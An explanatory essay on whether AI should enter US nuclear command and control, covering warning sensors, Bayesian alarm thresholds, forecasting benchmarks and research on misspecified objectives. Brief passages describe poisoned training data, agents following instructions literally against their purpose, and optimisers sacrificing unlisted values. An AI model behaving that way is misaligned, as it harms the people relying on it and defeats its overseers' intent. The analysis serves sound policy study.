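# AI in Nuclear Decision-Making: Objectivity, Speed, and Ethical and Political Judgement

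## How a nuclear decision is made and where AI could enter it

Nuclear decision-making is the process by which a government learns of a possible nuclear attack, judges whether the warning is real, decides what to do and delivers orders to its nuclear forces. The people, procedures, sensors and communication links involved are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Computers have been part of this process since the 1950s. Newer software can find patterns in sensor data that no programmer specified, and can discuss a crisis in ordinary language. It has become available as the United States is rebuilding its NC3. Some officers and scholars expect this kind of artificial intelligence (AI) to make nuclear decisions better informed and less prone to human bias. Others expect it to shorten deliberation and leave out whatever it cannot measure, especially the moral and political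 consequences.

NC3 serves deterrence, which *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes as preventing an attack by ensuring that any aggressor would suffer unacceptable consequences. The threat is credible only if the victim could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, which strategists call second-strike capability. Strategic stability exists when all sides have this capability and trust it, so that no state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. The American system must therefore ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, two requirements that are in tension.

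### From sensor to order

The United States is the best documented case, and a large missile attack would be the most demanding test of its system. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within minutes of liftoff. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missiles in mid-flight. Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice* that American practice requires independent data from both satellites and radars, which rely on different physics, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack.

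Officials assess a possible attack in a series of conferences over secure lines. In the first, they review only the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, they hold a missile attack conference to confirm the details and consider possible responses. The conferences link the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces. Everyone follows a script so that they share the essential facts quickly and someone records the decisions.

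Only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase, the "football", with the war plans and the means of communication. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses from options that planners prepared long before or that STRATCOM has adapted to the crisis. The options range from limited strikes to very large ones, and he can also wait. Hays lists three broad ways to respond to an attack: launching once the warning is unambiguous, launching after the first detonations, and riding out the whole attack before replying. The United States deliberately does not say which it would follow.

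If the president orders a strike, the command centre turns his choice into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once, including by satellite and through aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together. Most weapons also have electronic locks that open only with an authorised code. Missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled once launched.

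All of this may have to happen within minutes. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only a few minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles. Detection takes up the first minutes, and the order also needs time to reach the crews before the warheads do. The time left for the president depends on the kind of attack and on how long the officers need to agree about the data. This deadline applies only if a leader wants to launch before impact. Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders may have days or weeks in other scenarios.

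### The five functions of nuclear command

US doctrine divides the work into five functions, and they reach well beyond the half hour of an attack.

| Function | What it covers | What AI could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces and weapons | Predict breakdowns, schedule repairs, track the state of weapons and links |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for nuclear use | Sort intelligence on targets, compare options, update plans during a crisis |
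| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Merge satellite, radar and intelligence data, filter out false alarms, spot faulty sensors |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about using the weapons | Simulate an adversary's reactions, bring up options that the staff overlooked |
| Force direction | Carrying out orders to use, stop or disable weapons | Route messages around jamming, check that orders are authentic |

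Force management is routine work and the least disputed place to use AI. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* (August 2026) describes an Air Force search for a single AI interface to maintenance data now spread across 60 disconnected systems. A bad maintenance prediction wastes a spare part or an inspection, and people have time to check it.

The more concrete proposals are for situation monitoring. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. A system could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or check sensor readings for signs of a malfunction.

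The proposals for planning and decision-making go further. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe "adaptive targeting", in which software would re-rank targets as new intelligence came in, so a new launch detected by satellite would change the list of options while leaders were still conferring. Hays imagines something like a near-real-time war game that would estimate how an adversary might respond to each American move. In force direction, software is attractive because it can reroute messages through damaged networks faster than any operator. Speed is less clearly an advantage at the last step. Hays notes that designers meant the electronic locks to slow things down and leave room for a final human check.

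Specialists rank the risk of using AI in early warning differently. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, brought together 30 people from government, universities and policy institutes. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), says participants counted early warning among the low-stakes uses and planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier ones. Hays rates routine monitoring of warning sensors as low risk, but automated threat assessment as high risk when it relies on opaque models and drives a launch decision. The two rankings are compatible if early warning is split into separate tasks, such as merging radar tracks and concluding from them that a country is under attack.

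### Kinds of AI and how they fail

"AI" in these discussions covers rule-based programs, machine learning and large language models, which fail in different ways. A rule-based program follows if/then instructions written by people, such as "if a heat source is this bright and climbs this fast, report a launch." It fails when its input is false or when something happens that its programmers did not foresee. Afterwards, an engineer can usually find the rule that produced the error.

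A machine-learning program learns from many examples to distinguish a missile plume from, say, sunlight on cloud, instead of following rules written by people. The Federation of American Scientists' report lists the weaknesses of this approach. Performance drops when conditions differ from those in the examples, changes too small for a person to notice can fool the program, and an adversary with access to the training data can plant errors in it. Even experts often cannot explain a particular output. The dependence on examples is a particular problem for nuclear warning because nobody has a recording of a large nuclear attack, so the program has to be trained on data from tests, space launches and simulations instead.

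Large language models (LLMs) learn from very large amounts of text, and they answer questions and give reasons in ordinary language. They can state something false as fluently as something true. When a radar program mistakenly shows a missile track, a satellite can contradict it. But an LLM may give a tired staff officer a well-argued but wrong paragraph about an adversary's intentions, which no instrument measures. Developers also build agents, which are models that pursue a goal through many steps on their own. According to the same report, agents sometimes follow an instruction literally in a way that defeats its purpose.

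### What is in use and what is only proposed

Hays traces automation in US nuclear warning to the air defence computers of the 1950s, and by the 1970s American satellites were using automated recognition of infrared signatures to detect missile plumes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) is therefore using "AI" in its widest sense when it describes AI as integral to nuclear operations for decades. The Federation of American Scientists' report is more specific. It says that rule-based AI is used in several places, including to merge data from different command centres for early warning. It also says that the military is probably exploring machine learning, but that it is unclear whether generative AI, the family to which LLMs belong, has any role in NC3.

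Several projects are under way or on order. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans in 2026 for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* records that in August 2026 the head of STRATCOM, Admiral Richard Correll, listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks, alongside NC3 modernisation. He did not say in that list where in the system the AI would go. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) found contractors advertising for AI engineers to work at STRATCOM, one of them to make command and control less complex. Such advertisements are evidence of intent and funding, but not of any system in operation.

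Much of the rest is aspiration. Air Force and Space Force officers have talked about AI that would speed up decision cycles and get orders through securely, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. Yet Hays found in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written on AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work on the cybersecurity of NC3 continued.

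Two published judgements appear to conflict. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. Two months earlier, Saltini and her colleagues had written that the integration of cutting-edge AI was very probably already happening. Shanahan's claim is hard to reconcile with the rule-based systems unless "AI" means newer techniques, and it is harder to defend as a claim about intentions now that the Pentagon is seeking AI for missile warning. The evidence from Saltini and her colleagues is also thin. They cite STRATCOM's statements of interest and the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let US nuclear laboratories test their models, but testing what a model can do with nuclear research questions is very different from relying on one in a command post.

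AI may enter nuclear decision-making without anyone deciding that it should. Many nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems also serve conventional forces, so a tool bought for ordinary military intelligence can end up shaping a nuclear assessment. Shanahan's main worry is that leaders would not know this was happening. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026), former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss how AI is beginning to enter command and warning. AI can also affect nuclear decisions from outside the command chain. If one state's AI could reliably find another's submarines or mobile launchers, the second state would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, and both would have more reason to strike early.

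Secrecy limits how much outsiders can verify. The US nuclear command and control system is made up of more than 200 smaller systems, and the Pentagon classifies its rules for certifying them, along with the details of modern weapon locks. The participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed US guidance for judging proposals to add AI. Outsiders mostly see procurement notices, testimony and speeches, from which they can learn more about plans than about performance.

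Less is publicly known about the other large arsenals. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's NC3 as similar to America's, a huge and ageing network under a single decision-maker. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for semi-automatic retaliation. China's system is simpler and has less old hardware to work around, so China could install new technology sooner. Specialists at the 2025 workshop mostly thought that China was moving towards "intelligent" warfare under increasingly central command, but acknowledged that there was little public information. They added that Washington and Beijing each assume the other is pursuing nuclear uses of AI. In November 2024, the two governments agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not settle what software may do before that decision.

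### Answers and choices

Supporters of AI in nuclear decision-making mostly promise objectivity and productivity. An objective assessment follows from the evidence, does not vary with mood, rank or the wording of a question, and can be checked by others. Productivity is how much information or how many options a staff can process well in a given time. Critics fear losing socio-political judgement, which is the ability to judge, in a particular situation, what an act means to adversaries, allies and publics, and which consequences matter.

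Each of these matters at a different point in the chain. Whether a rocket has been launched and where it will land are questions of fact, and everybody will know the answers within half an hour. Whether the launch is an attack, a test or an accident is also a question of fact, but part of the evidence lies in a foreign government's intentions, and Agahi doubts that systems good at detecting launches will have the political and military context to tell. Predicting how an adversary would respond to a limited strike is harder still. Forecasts of ordinary events can be checked against outcomes. The New Republic reports that one defence contractor's system made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got 25,000 right, or 78 per cent, though this means little unless we know how hard they were. Nobody can compile a similar record for responses to nuclear strikes. A better sensor could not settle which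 option to order, or whether to order any.

The technical stages also involve choices. Suppose software estimates the probability *p* that an attack is under way. Let *M* be the harm of dismissing a real attack and *F* the harm of treating a false alarm as real. To minimise expected harm, the system should report an attack only when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold is 90 per cent. If they are equally bad, it is 50 per cent. The same data, giving an estimate of 70 per cent, would lead the system to report an attack under the second threshold but not the first. Better data and software can improve the estimate of *p*, but they cannot determine *F* and *M*, which are judgements about how bad each error would be. The dispute over AI in nuclear command is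 therefore about which parts of a nuclear decision have answers a machine could get right, and which are choices.

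## The case that AI would make nuclear judgement more objective and faster

Most of the officers who want AI in nuclear command want it for staff work. In November 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, said that when a president told him what he wanted done, he would much rather promise options in a couple of minutes than ask for a couple of hours to work out how to do it. The War Zone reports that Cotton also wanted to save terabytes of data that would otherwise go to waste, and to get faster reports on intelligence and the state of his own forces. He added that STRATCOM did not have, and never would have, an equivalent of the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

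Major General Ty Neuman, the director of plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, was blunter. He said in 2025 that speed was probably AI's most critical benefit, and that without AI "we're going to lose". Cotton also thought AI would strengthen deterrence. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, he expected it to provide "decision advantage", which roughly means understanding a situation and acting on it sooner than the adversary does. He also wanted research on the dangers, including models that behave unexpectedly and AI that influences nuclear decisions indirectly. In the magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025), his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, talks of turning an advantage in data into "decision advantage", and then into an advantage in war.

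The officers agree that a person must make the decision, though Neuman, speaking about communications, saw that person's job mainly as checking that the data was correct. The officers and the scholars who side with them argue that people under stress misread evidence, that machines can combine more data than analysts can and detect faulty sensors, and that software can test more options than a staff has time for.

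### Human error and statistical rules

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders fit new information to what they already believe and tend to see an adversary's behaviour as more centrally planned than it is. An officer in a warning centre who expects an attack will be quicker to see one in an ambiguous signal.

A conventional military case shows the danger of human misjudgement under stress. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Supporters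 of AI worry about this kind of error. Better sensors would not have saved the airliner, because the altitude data was already correct. Software would have had to point out the contradiction between the data and the crew's reports, and the captain would have had to believe it.

The best evidence for preferring a rule to an expert comes from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as who would complete a training course or commit another crime. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies and found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas clearly beat the experts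 in a third to nearly half of the studies, and the experts clearly beat the formulas in only 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, they performed about equally well.

One argument for AI's objectivity is consistency. A formula gives the same fact the same weight regardless of when it is used or who is in the room, which is a large part of what objectivity means here. An LLM is not automatically consistent, since it can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

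Meehl's formulas came from fields with hundreds or thousands of past cases whose outcomes were known, but nuclear war offers almost none. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, in 1945, against a country that had none. Meehl also recognised that a formula should sometimes be ignored. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, and we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula because the broken leg is decisive and too rare to be in the data. A nuclear crisis may involve many facts of this kind. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl answered in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that people who are free to override a formula find far too many exceptions. They were right about parole boards and clinics, but they could show it only because predictions in those fields could be compared with what later happened.

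The psychological research applies to some nuclear tasks but not others. Missile warning produces thousands of cases a month, and officers soon learn which were real.

### Removing false tracks and combining sensors

The Space Force project to remove false missile tracks is the closest equivalent in nuclear warning to one of Meehl's formulas. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. If both figures describe the same tracks, only about five a month are real. Anita McCorvey, who looks after the warning satellites for the Space Force, proposed software that would learn from operators' logs, weigh dozens of features of each track and sort them in real time. Her proposal won $3 million of a $5.4 million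 budget in an internal competition, and the Space Force planned to accept the software for operational use in early 2025.

In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the method removed 80 per cent of the false ones and discarded no real event. At Sodders's ratio, that would leave 240 false tracks for each real one and cut an operator's monthly load from 6,500 to about 1,300. This is a big productivity gain, and it probably improves accuracy too, because people who stare at false alarms all day stop looking carefully.

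The claim that the program missed "no real event" is weaker than it sounds, though. Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the trial, but if they were as rare as in daily work, there were about 83. A program that misses none of 83 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3.6 per cent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases). That rate would be fine in most software but is high for missile warning, and the trial would have to include many more real launches to lower that limit.

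John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the contractor, told C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, that the software would still show operators the tracks that do not look like real missiles and leave the decision to them. Operators who check every doubtful track will save less time than the trial suggests, but if they stop checking, they will miss any real missile the software wrongly rejects. The Space Force has to decide how much checking to require. Stengel also said the problem grows as the hardware improves, because more sensitive sensors pick up more things that are not missiles. When a country fields a new weapon, engineers have to add it to the training data before the program can be expected to recognise it.

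The Pentagon's newer plan is much broader. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), a call for bids due on 24 September 2026, describes a system that would combine live video and location data with the satellite, radar and intelligence feeds in one continuously updated picture. Existing tools struggle to tell apart objects that fly close together, and their models of enemy weapons go out of date. The new system must show results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two, and handle bursts of up to five gigabytes a minute, which is faster than any team of analysts could read. Bidders must also supply a confidence score for each output, its reasoning, and a record of where the data came from. If they deliver all this, other people will be able to check the machine's assessment, which they can't do with an officer's hunch.

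Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) explains the plan in terms of missile defence, where crews must quickly decide which targets to engage with a few expensive interceptors. The project description does not mention nuclear weapons, but any tool that identifies missiles would also be useful for nuclear warning. The Defense Innovation Unit wants alerts that can feed an analyst who approves each step, a person who only supervises, or a fully automated process. The generals' promise that a human will make the decision to use nuclear weapons does not cover how the data is handled beforehand.

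Combining sources can also expose a broken instrument. Agahi notes that technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms. Suppose a satellite reports a launch, but a radar that should detect the missile minutes later finds nothing. Software with the coverage and fault history of both instruments can lower its estimate of the likelihood of an attack and alert engineers to a possible satellite fault. Officers already make such comparisons over secure lines, but software would make them constantly and across far more instruments. Support for this use extends beyond the armed forces. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), which works to reduce nuclear dangers, lists improved warning among the opportunities and new pathways to escalation among the risks.

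### How much an alarm proves

A very accurate detector can still be wrong nearly every time it sounds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, explains why. Take an imaginary detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 cases in which there is no attack. Let *q* be the chance of an attack before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior. Then

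chance of attack, given an alarm = 0.99*q* / (0.99*q* + 0.001(1 − *q*))

If *q* is one in a million, only about 0.1 per cent of alarms are real. A million cases include one attack, which the detector almost certainly catches, and produce about 1,000 false alarms. If *q* is one in a hundred, 10,000 cases include 100 attacks, of which the same detector catches 99, and 9,900 quiet cases, which produce about 10 false alarms. Then 99 alarms out of 109, or 91 per cent, are real.

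Technology can improve on this in two ways, by making the detector better or by adding another that works independently.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | The detector above | A detector with 100 times fewer false alarms | Two of the original detectors, independent, both sounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

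The last column is the best argument for merging data. Two mediocre detectors that agree give stronger evidence than one excellent detector, as long as they do not make the same mistake for the same reason. If the same faulty software processes both detectors' data, the second alarm adds almost no evidence, and a system that merges all the data could create that problem.

The prior probability of an attack matters more than any of this. It might be one in a million on a quiet Sunday and one in a hundred in the second week of a war with another nuclear power. With the original detector and the earlier threshold of 90 per cent, the system would report an attack in wartime but not on the quiet Sunday. Officials cannot find this probability by counting past cases, because no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack. They have to judge what a foreign government wants, what it fears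 and whether its leader thinks he is losing. This is a judgement about politics, and it is separate from the question of how bad each kind of error would be. Two sensible officials could reach probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred, which would far outweigh the improvement in the sensor.

Supporters of AI can reasonably reply that officers already use a prior probability, whether they know it or not, and keep it in their heads, where mood and rank can affect it. Software could make them write it down, then show the president how the assessment would change if the number were ten times too high. That would make the assessment more objective even if the number remained a guess.

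AI could also make judgement less objective. A confidence score of the kind the Defense Innovation Unit wants depends on a prior, which is an assumption about how common real threats are. Suppose developers train a program on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and it gives a new track a score of 99 per cent. That score is right if half of all tracks are real. If there are 1,200 false tracks for every real one, the same evidence implies a less than 8 per cent chance that the track is real. Engineers know how to correct for this, but they need to know the true proportion. They can get it from logs for missile tracks, but for nuclear attacks they would have to rely on someone's estimate.

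### Testing options against an imagined adversary

The most ambitious proposal is to use AI to predict an adversary's reactions. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, first published by RealClearDefense, Peters (2026) imagines American planners in a war with China who wonder how far they can go without provoking a nuclear reply. Peters runs a national security centre at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. His model would contain profiles of individual Chinese leaders, assumptions about China's aims and its stake in the war, and the current positions of all forces. For a conventional attack on a naval base on Hainan island, it might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2 per cent chance of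 one on Hawaii.

Peters invented these figures to illustrate why a planner might want such estimates. In the example, a strike that looked attractive on military grounds turns out to carry a one-in-eight chance of a nuclear reply. The model could also compare nuclear options by how likely each is to end the war or lead to a full-scale exchange. With its help, a staff that has time to think through three options could look at thirty. Peters would treat the result as "a single input" and leave people to choose the action and the targets.

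Nobody could tell whether the 10 per cent for Guam should be 3 per cent or 25, because there is no record of responses to nuclear strikes to check it against. Of the inputs Peters lists, only the position of the forces is close to a measurement. The rest are opinions about Chinese leaders, which the model would turn into percentages.

Leo Keay, a researcher who runs such simulations, thinks they shouldn't be judged by how well they predict. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, he describes giving an LLM doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, along with a procedure that makes it weigh escalation against restraint at each decision. He then runs a scenario, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030 or a war between the United States, China and Russia in 2035, hundreds of times under varying conditions to find the routes by which a conflict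 spreads or stops. In his simulations, nuclear weapons tended to appear when a side was about to lose the regional conventional war, well before its survival as a state was in doubt. Their use usually stayed limited, and decisive victories were rare.

This use is more defensible than Peters's because planners can judge the output. If the software finds a route to escalation they had overlooked, they can examine each step and decide whether it is plausible, and how often the route came up matters little. Keay argues that refusing such a tool is also risky, because nuclear strategy already rests on a few historical crises and a limited number of war games.

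However, Keay's findings are partly about how often things happen, which raises the same problem. A thousand runs show precisely what the model tends to do, but they don't make it a better guide to what Xi Jinping would do. Keay reports that tabletop exercises with people led him to similar conclusions about when nuclear weapons come into play. This is encouraging, but the agreement would be stronger evidence if he had not built lessons from such exercises into his simulations.

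### AI against skilled forecasters

Peters concludes that if AI can predict an adversary's response better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it. Forecasting tournaments test a similar ability. The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people with exceptional records of estimating the probability of world events.

By 2026 AI had come very close to superforecasters in accuracy, and it had probably caught up on one benchmark, ForecastBench, which scores forecasts of events that have not yet happened. On 20 April 2026 the superforecasters' median forecast scored 70.9 on the benchmark's overall index and the best AI system, from the company Cassi, scored 67.9, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). By July the difference was no longer statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models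 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports the same for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which more often require judgement about one-off events. The institute, which runs the benchmark, warns that it last collected superforecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

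AI has done less well against more recent human opponents on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the platform's analyses, a team of its professional forecasters scored higher than a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025, although one of the four leads was within the margin of error. The professionals were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026, and a straight-line projection suggested that bots that work from a single prompt would pass them around June 2027. The same synthesis cites an experiment that may be the most relevant result for the generals, since they are asking for an assistant. In this experiment with 991 people, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made human forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate.

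Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its points are specific. The 2024 forecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better. Some of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo or whether July would be the warmest on record, were very different from the new situations with little data that the company's clients ask about. The company also notes that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The top two AI systems in April also used crowd forecasts, which a president will not have when asking how Moscow will respond to a strike in the next hour.

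AI systems are gaining on superforecasters, so it would be unwise to rest the case against Peters on AI continuing to lose to them. Forecasting tournaments cannot test AI on the kind of question that nuclear decisions raise, because tournament questions resolve by the hundred and many have close precedents.

The shortage of cases limits people as well. No general has a record of predicting nuclear exchanges, so Peters could argue that his untested model has to beat only untested officers. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof of the model's accuracy but not the staff's. His condition is still unmet, however, because nobody can score either of them. Planners could partly test it by having the model and the staff predict smaller events, such as how Beijing will respond to a naval patrol, an arms sale or new sanctions, and recording how often each is right. If the model did better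 over several hundred predictions, planners would have a reason to use its predictions in the first days of a crisis, though they would still have learned very little about what a government does after the first nuclear explosion.

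## The case that AI would optimise for efficiency and miss wider consequences

A president who could perfectly forecast Beijing's response to a strike would still have to decide how much each outcome matters before ordering it. Critics of AI in nuclear command think a machine would get this judgement wrong. Their better argument is that an automated system optimises for whatever goals its designers managed to write down, and the gravest consequences of a nuclear decision are the hardest to write down. Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (2021) reports a cruder version, that machines "programmed for profit and efficiency" would tend to assume the worst, but a military would have no reason to buy a warning system that maximised profit.

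In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that learning machines might one day program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything else, including national survival.

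### From a purpose to a formula

An automated system needs an objective function, the quantity it maximises or minimises. *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* describes this function as a proxy for what people want the system to do. A program that sorts missile tracks might minimise the number it mislabels, but the objective for software that recommends a response to an attack has to cover everything that makes one response better than another.

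In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into prediction, which fills in missing information, and judgement, which settles what each outcome is worth. AI makes prediction easier, and this makes judgement more valuable because decisions need both. They consider defining the objective function the supreme act of judgement. It depends on political preferences and moral values, and AI is of little help with either. Automation does well in logistics, where data are plentiful and goals are clear, but strategy and command lack both. Where the goal is clear but the data are poor, as is often the case in targeting, a machine may efficiently attack the wrong thing.

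Software that ranks options for a limited nuclear strike can calculate flight times, targets destroyed and weapons used. It can also estimate deaths from blast and fallout, though someone still has to decide how much the deaths of foreign civilians count against a military gain. But there is no unit for measuring whether South Korea would still trust American protection after a strike near its border, or how frightened the adversary would be and what he might do as a result. The designers can either leave these things out, which gives them a weight of zero, or choose a number that nobody can defend.

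*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, a paper from the US National Defense University by Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, shows how easily a calculation can miss wider consequences. It weighs false alarms against missed attacks using the same kind of threshold as the one worked out earlier. It measures losses in combat deaths because its data come from a database of wars since 1816 that lists dates, combat deaths, outcomes and little else. The heaviest loss it finds for a defender is the Soviet Union's 7.5 million in the Second World War. Historians usually put all Soviet deaths in that war at about 27 million, most of them civilians. The calculation omits civilian deaths because the database does not list them, and the paper does not argue that civilians are unimportant. The paper is a theoretical exercise, and Standley and his colleagues acknowledge that war is never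 solely rational.

### What happens to the things left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically when an incomplete objective is harmful, even if the program improves the things the objective lists. In the paper's model, people value several goods, resources are limited, and a program is designed to increase only the goods in its objective. Any resource that supports an unlisted good could support a listed one instead, so the program keeps shifting resources until the unlisted goods are at their minimum.

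One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples has four goods whose squared amounts can add up to no more than 100. If each good stands at 5, the limit is reached and the total value is 20. If a program's objective includes only two of the goods, and no good can fall below zero, the program will raise those two to about 7.1 each and cut the other two to zero. Its score rises from 10 to about 14, while the total value falls from 20 to about 14. They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, the total value will end up below any given level if an omitted good can fall far enough.

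In nuclear planning, for example, software might score a country's forces by how many missiles would survive a first strike. It would favour dispersing the launchers, keeping bombers in the air and cutting steps from the launch procedure, because each change would raise the score. Each would also alarm the adversary or leave less time for checking, but the score would not include these effects.

A complete list does not remove the danger. The philosopher Sven Neth examined the same model in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) and objected that a formula can respond to every good and still be too simple. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues followed this up in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) and found that such formulas can also be catastrophic. They also describe a hypothetical program that controls two switches at a railway junction. It gives three of the four possible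 settings the same value as its human owners do, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains collide, so it will choose the crash.

These results show what can happen when a program optimises its objective as far as possible and nobody corrects it. They do not show how likely a bad objective is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that people can avoid the loss, at least in theory, by revising the objective as they see its effects. Planners could do this with peacetime force posture, but not once missiles have been launched. The theorems are therefore a much stronger argument against systems that would act by themselves than against software whose advice a person reviews.

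### The same evidence and opposite advice

Values also matter when the software only advises. Let *L*<sub>false</sub> be the loss from acting on a false alarm and *L*<sub>miss</sub> the loss from ignoring a real attack. The earlier threshold for reporting an attack then becomes a threshold for launching. The system advises launch when

probability of attack > *L*<sub>false</sub> / (*L*<sub>false</sub> + *L*<sub>miss</sub>)

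Suppose one team of designers counts only its own country's missiles. Launching on a false alarm would waste 100 of them, and waiting through a real attack would lose 400 in their silos, so the team sets its system's threshold for launching at a 20 per cent chance of attack. A second team counts the war that a mistaken launch would start, and judges it 99 times as bad as waiting through a real attack, so it sets the threshold at 99 per cent. If both systems receive the estimate from the earlier wartime example of Bayes' rule, a 91 per cent chance of attack, it will be above the first system's threshold and below the second's.

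| What the designers counted | *L*<sub>false</sub> | *L*<sub>miss</sub> | Threshold | Expected loss if it launches | Expected loss if it waits | Advice at 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own missiles | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.09 | 3.64 | Launch |
| The war a mistake would start | 99 | 1 | 99% | 8.91 | 0.91 | Wait |

The systems have the same sensors, software and evidence, and differ only in their values. A better radar would make them agree only if it moved the probability below 20 per cent or above 99.

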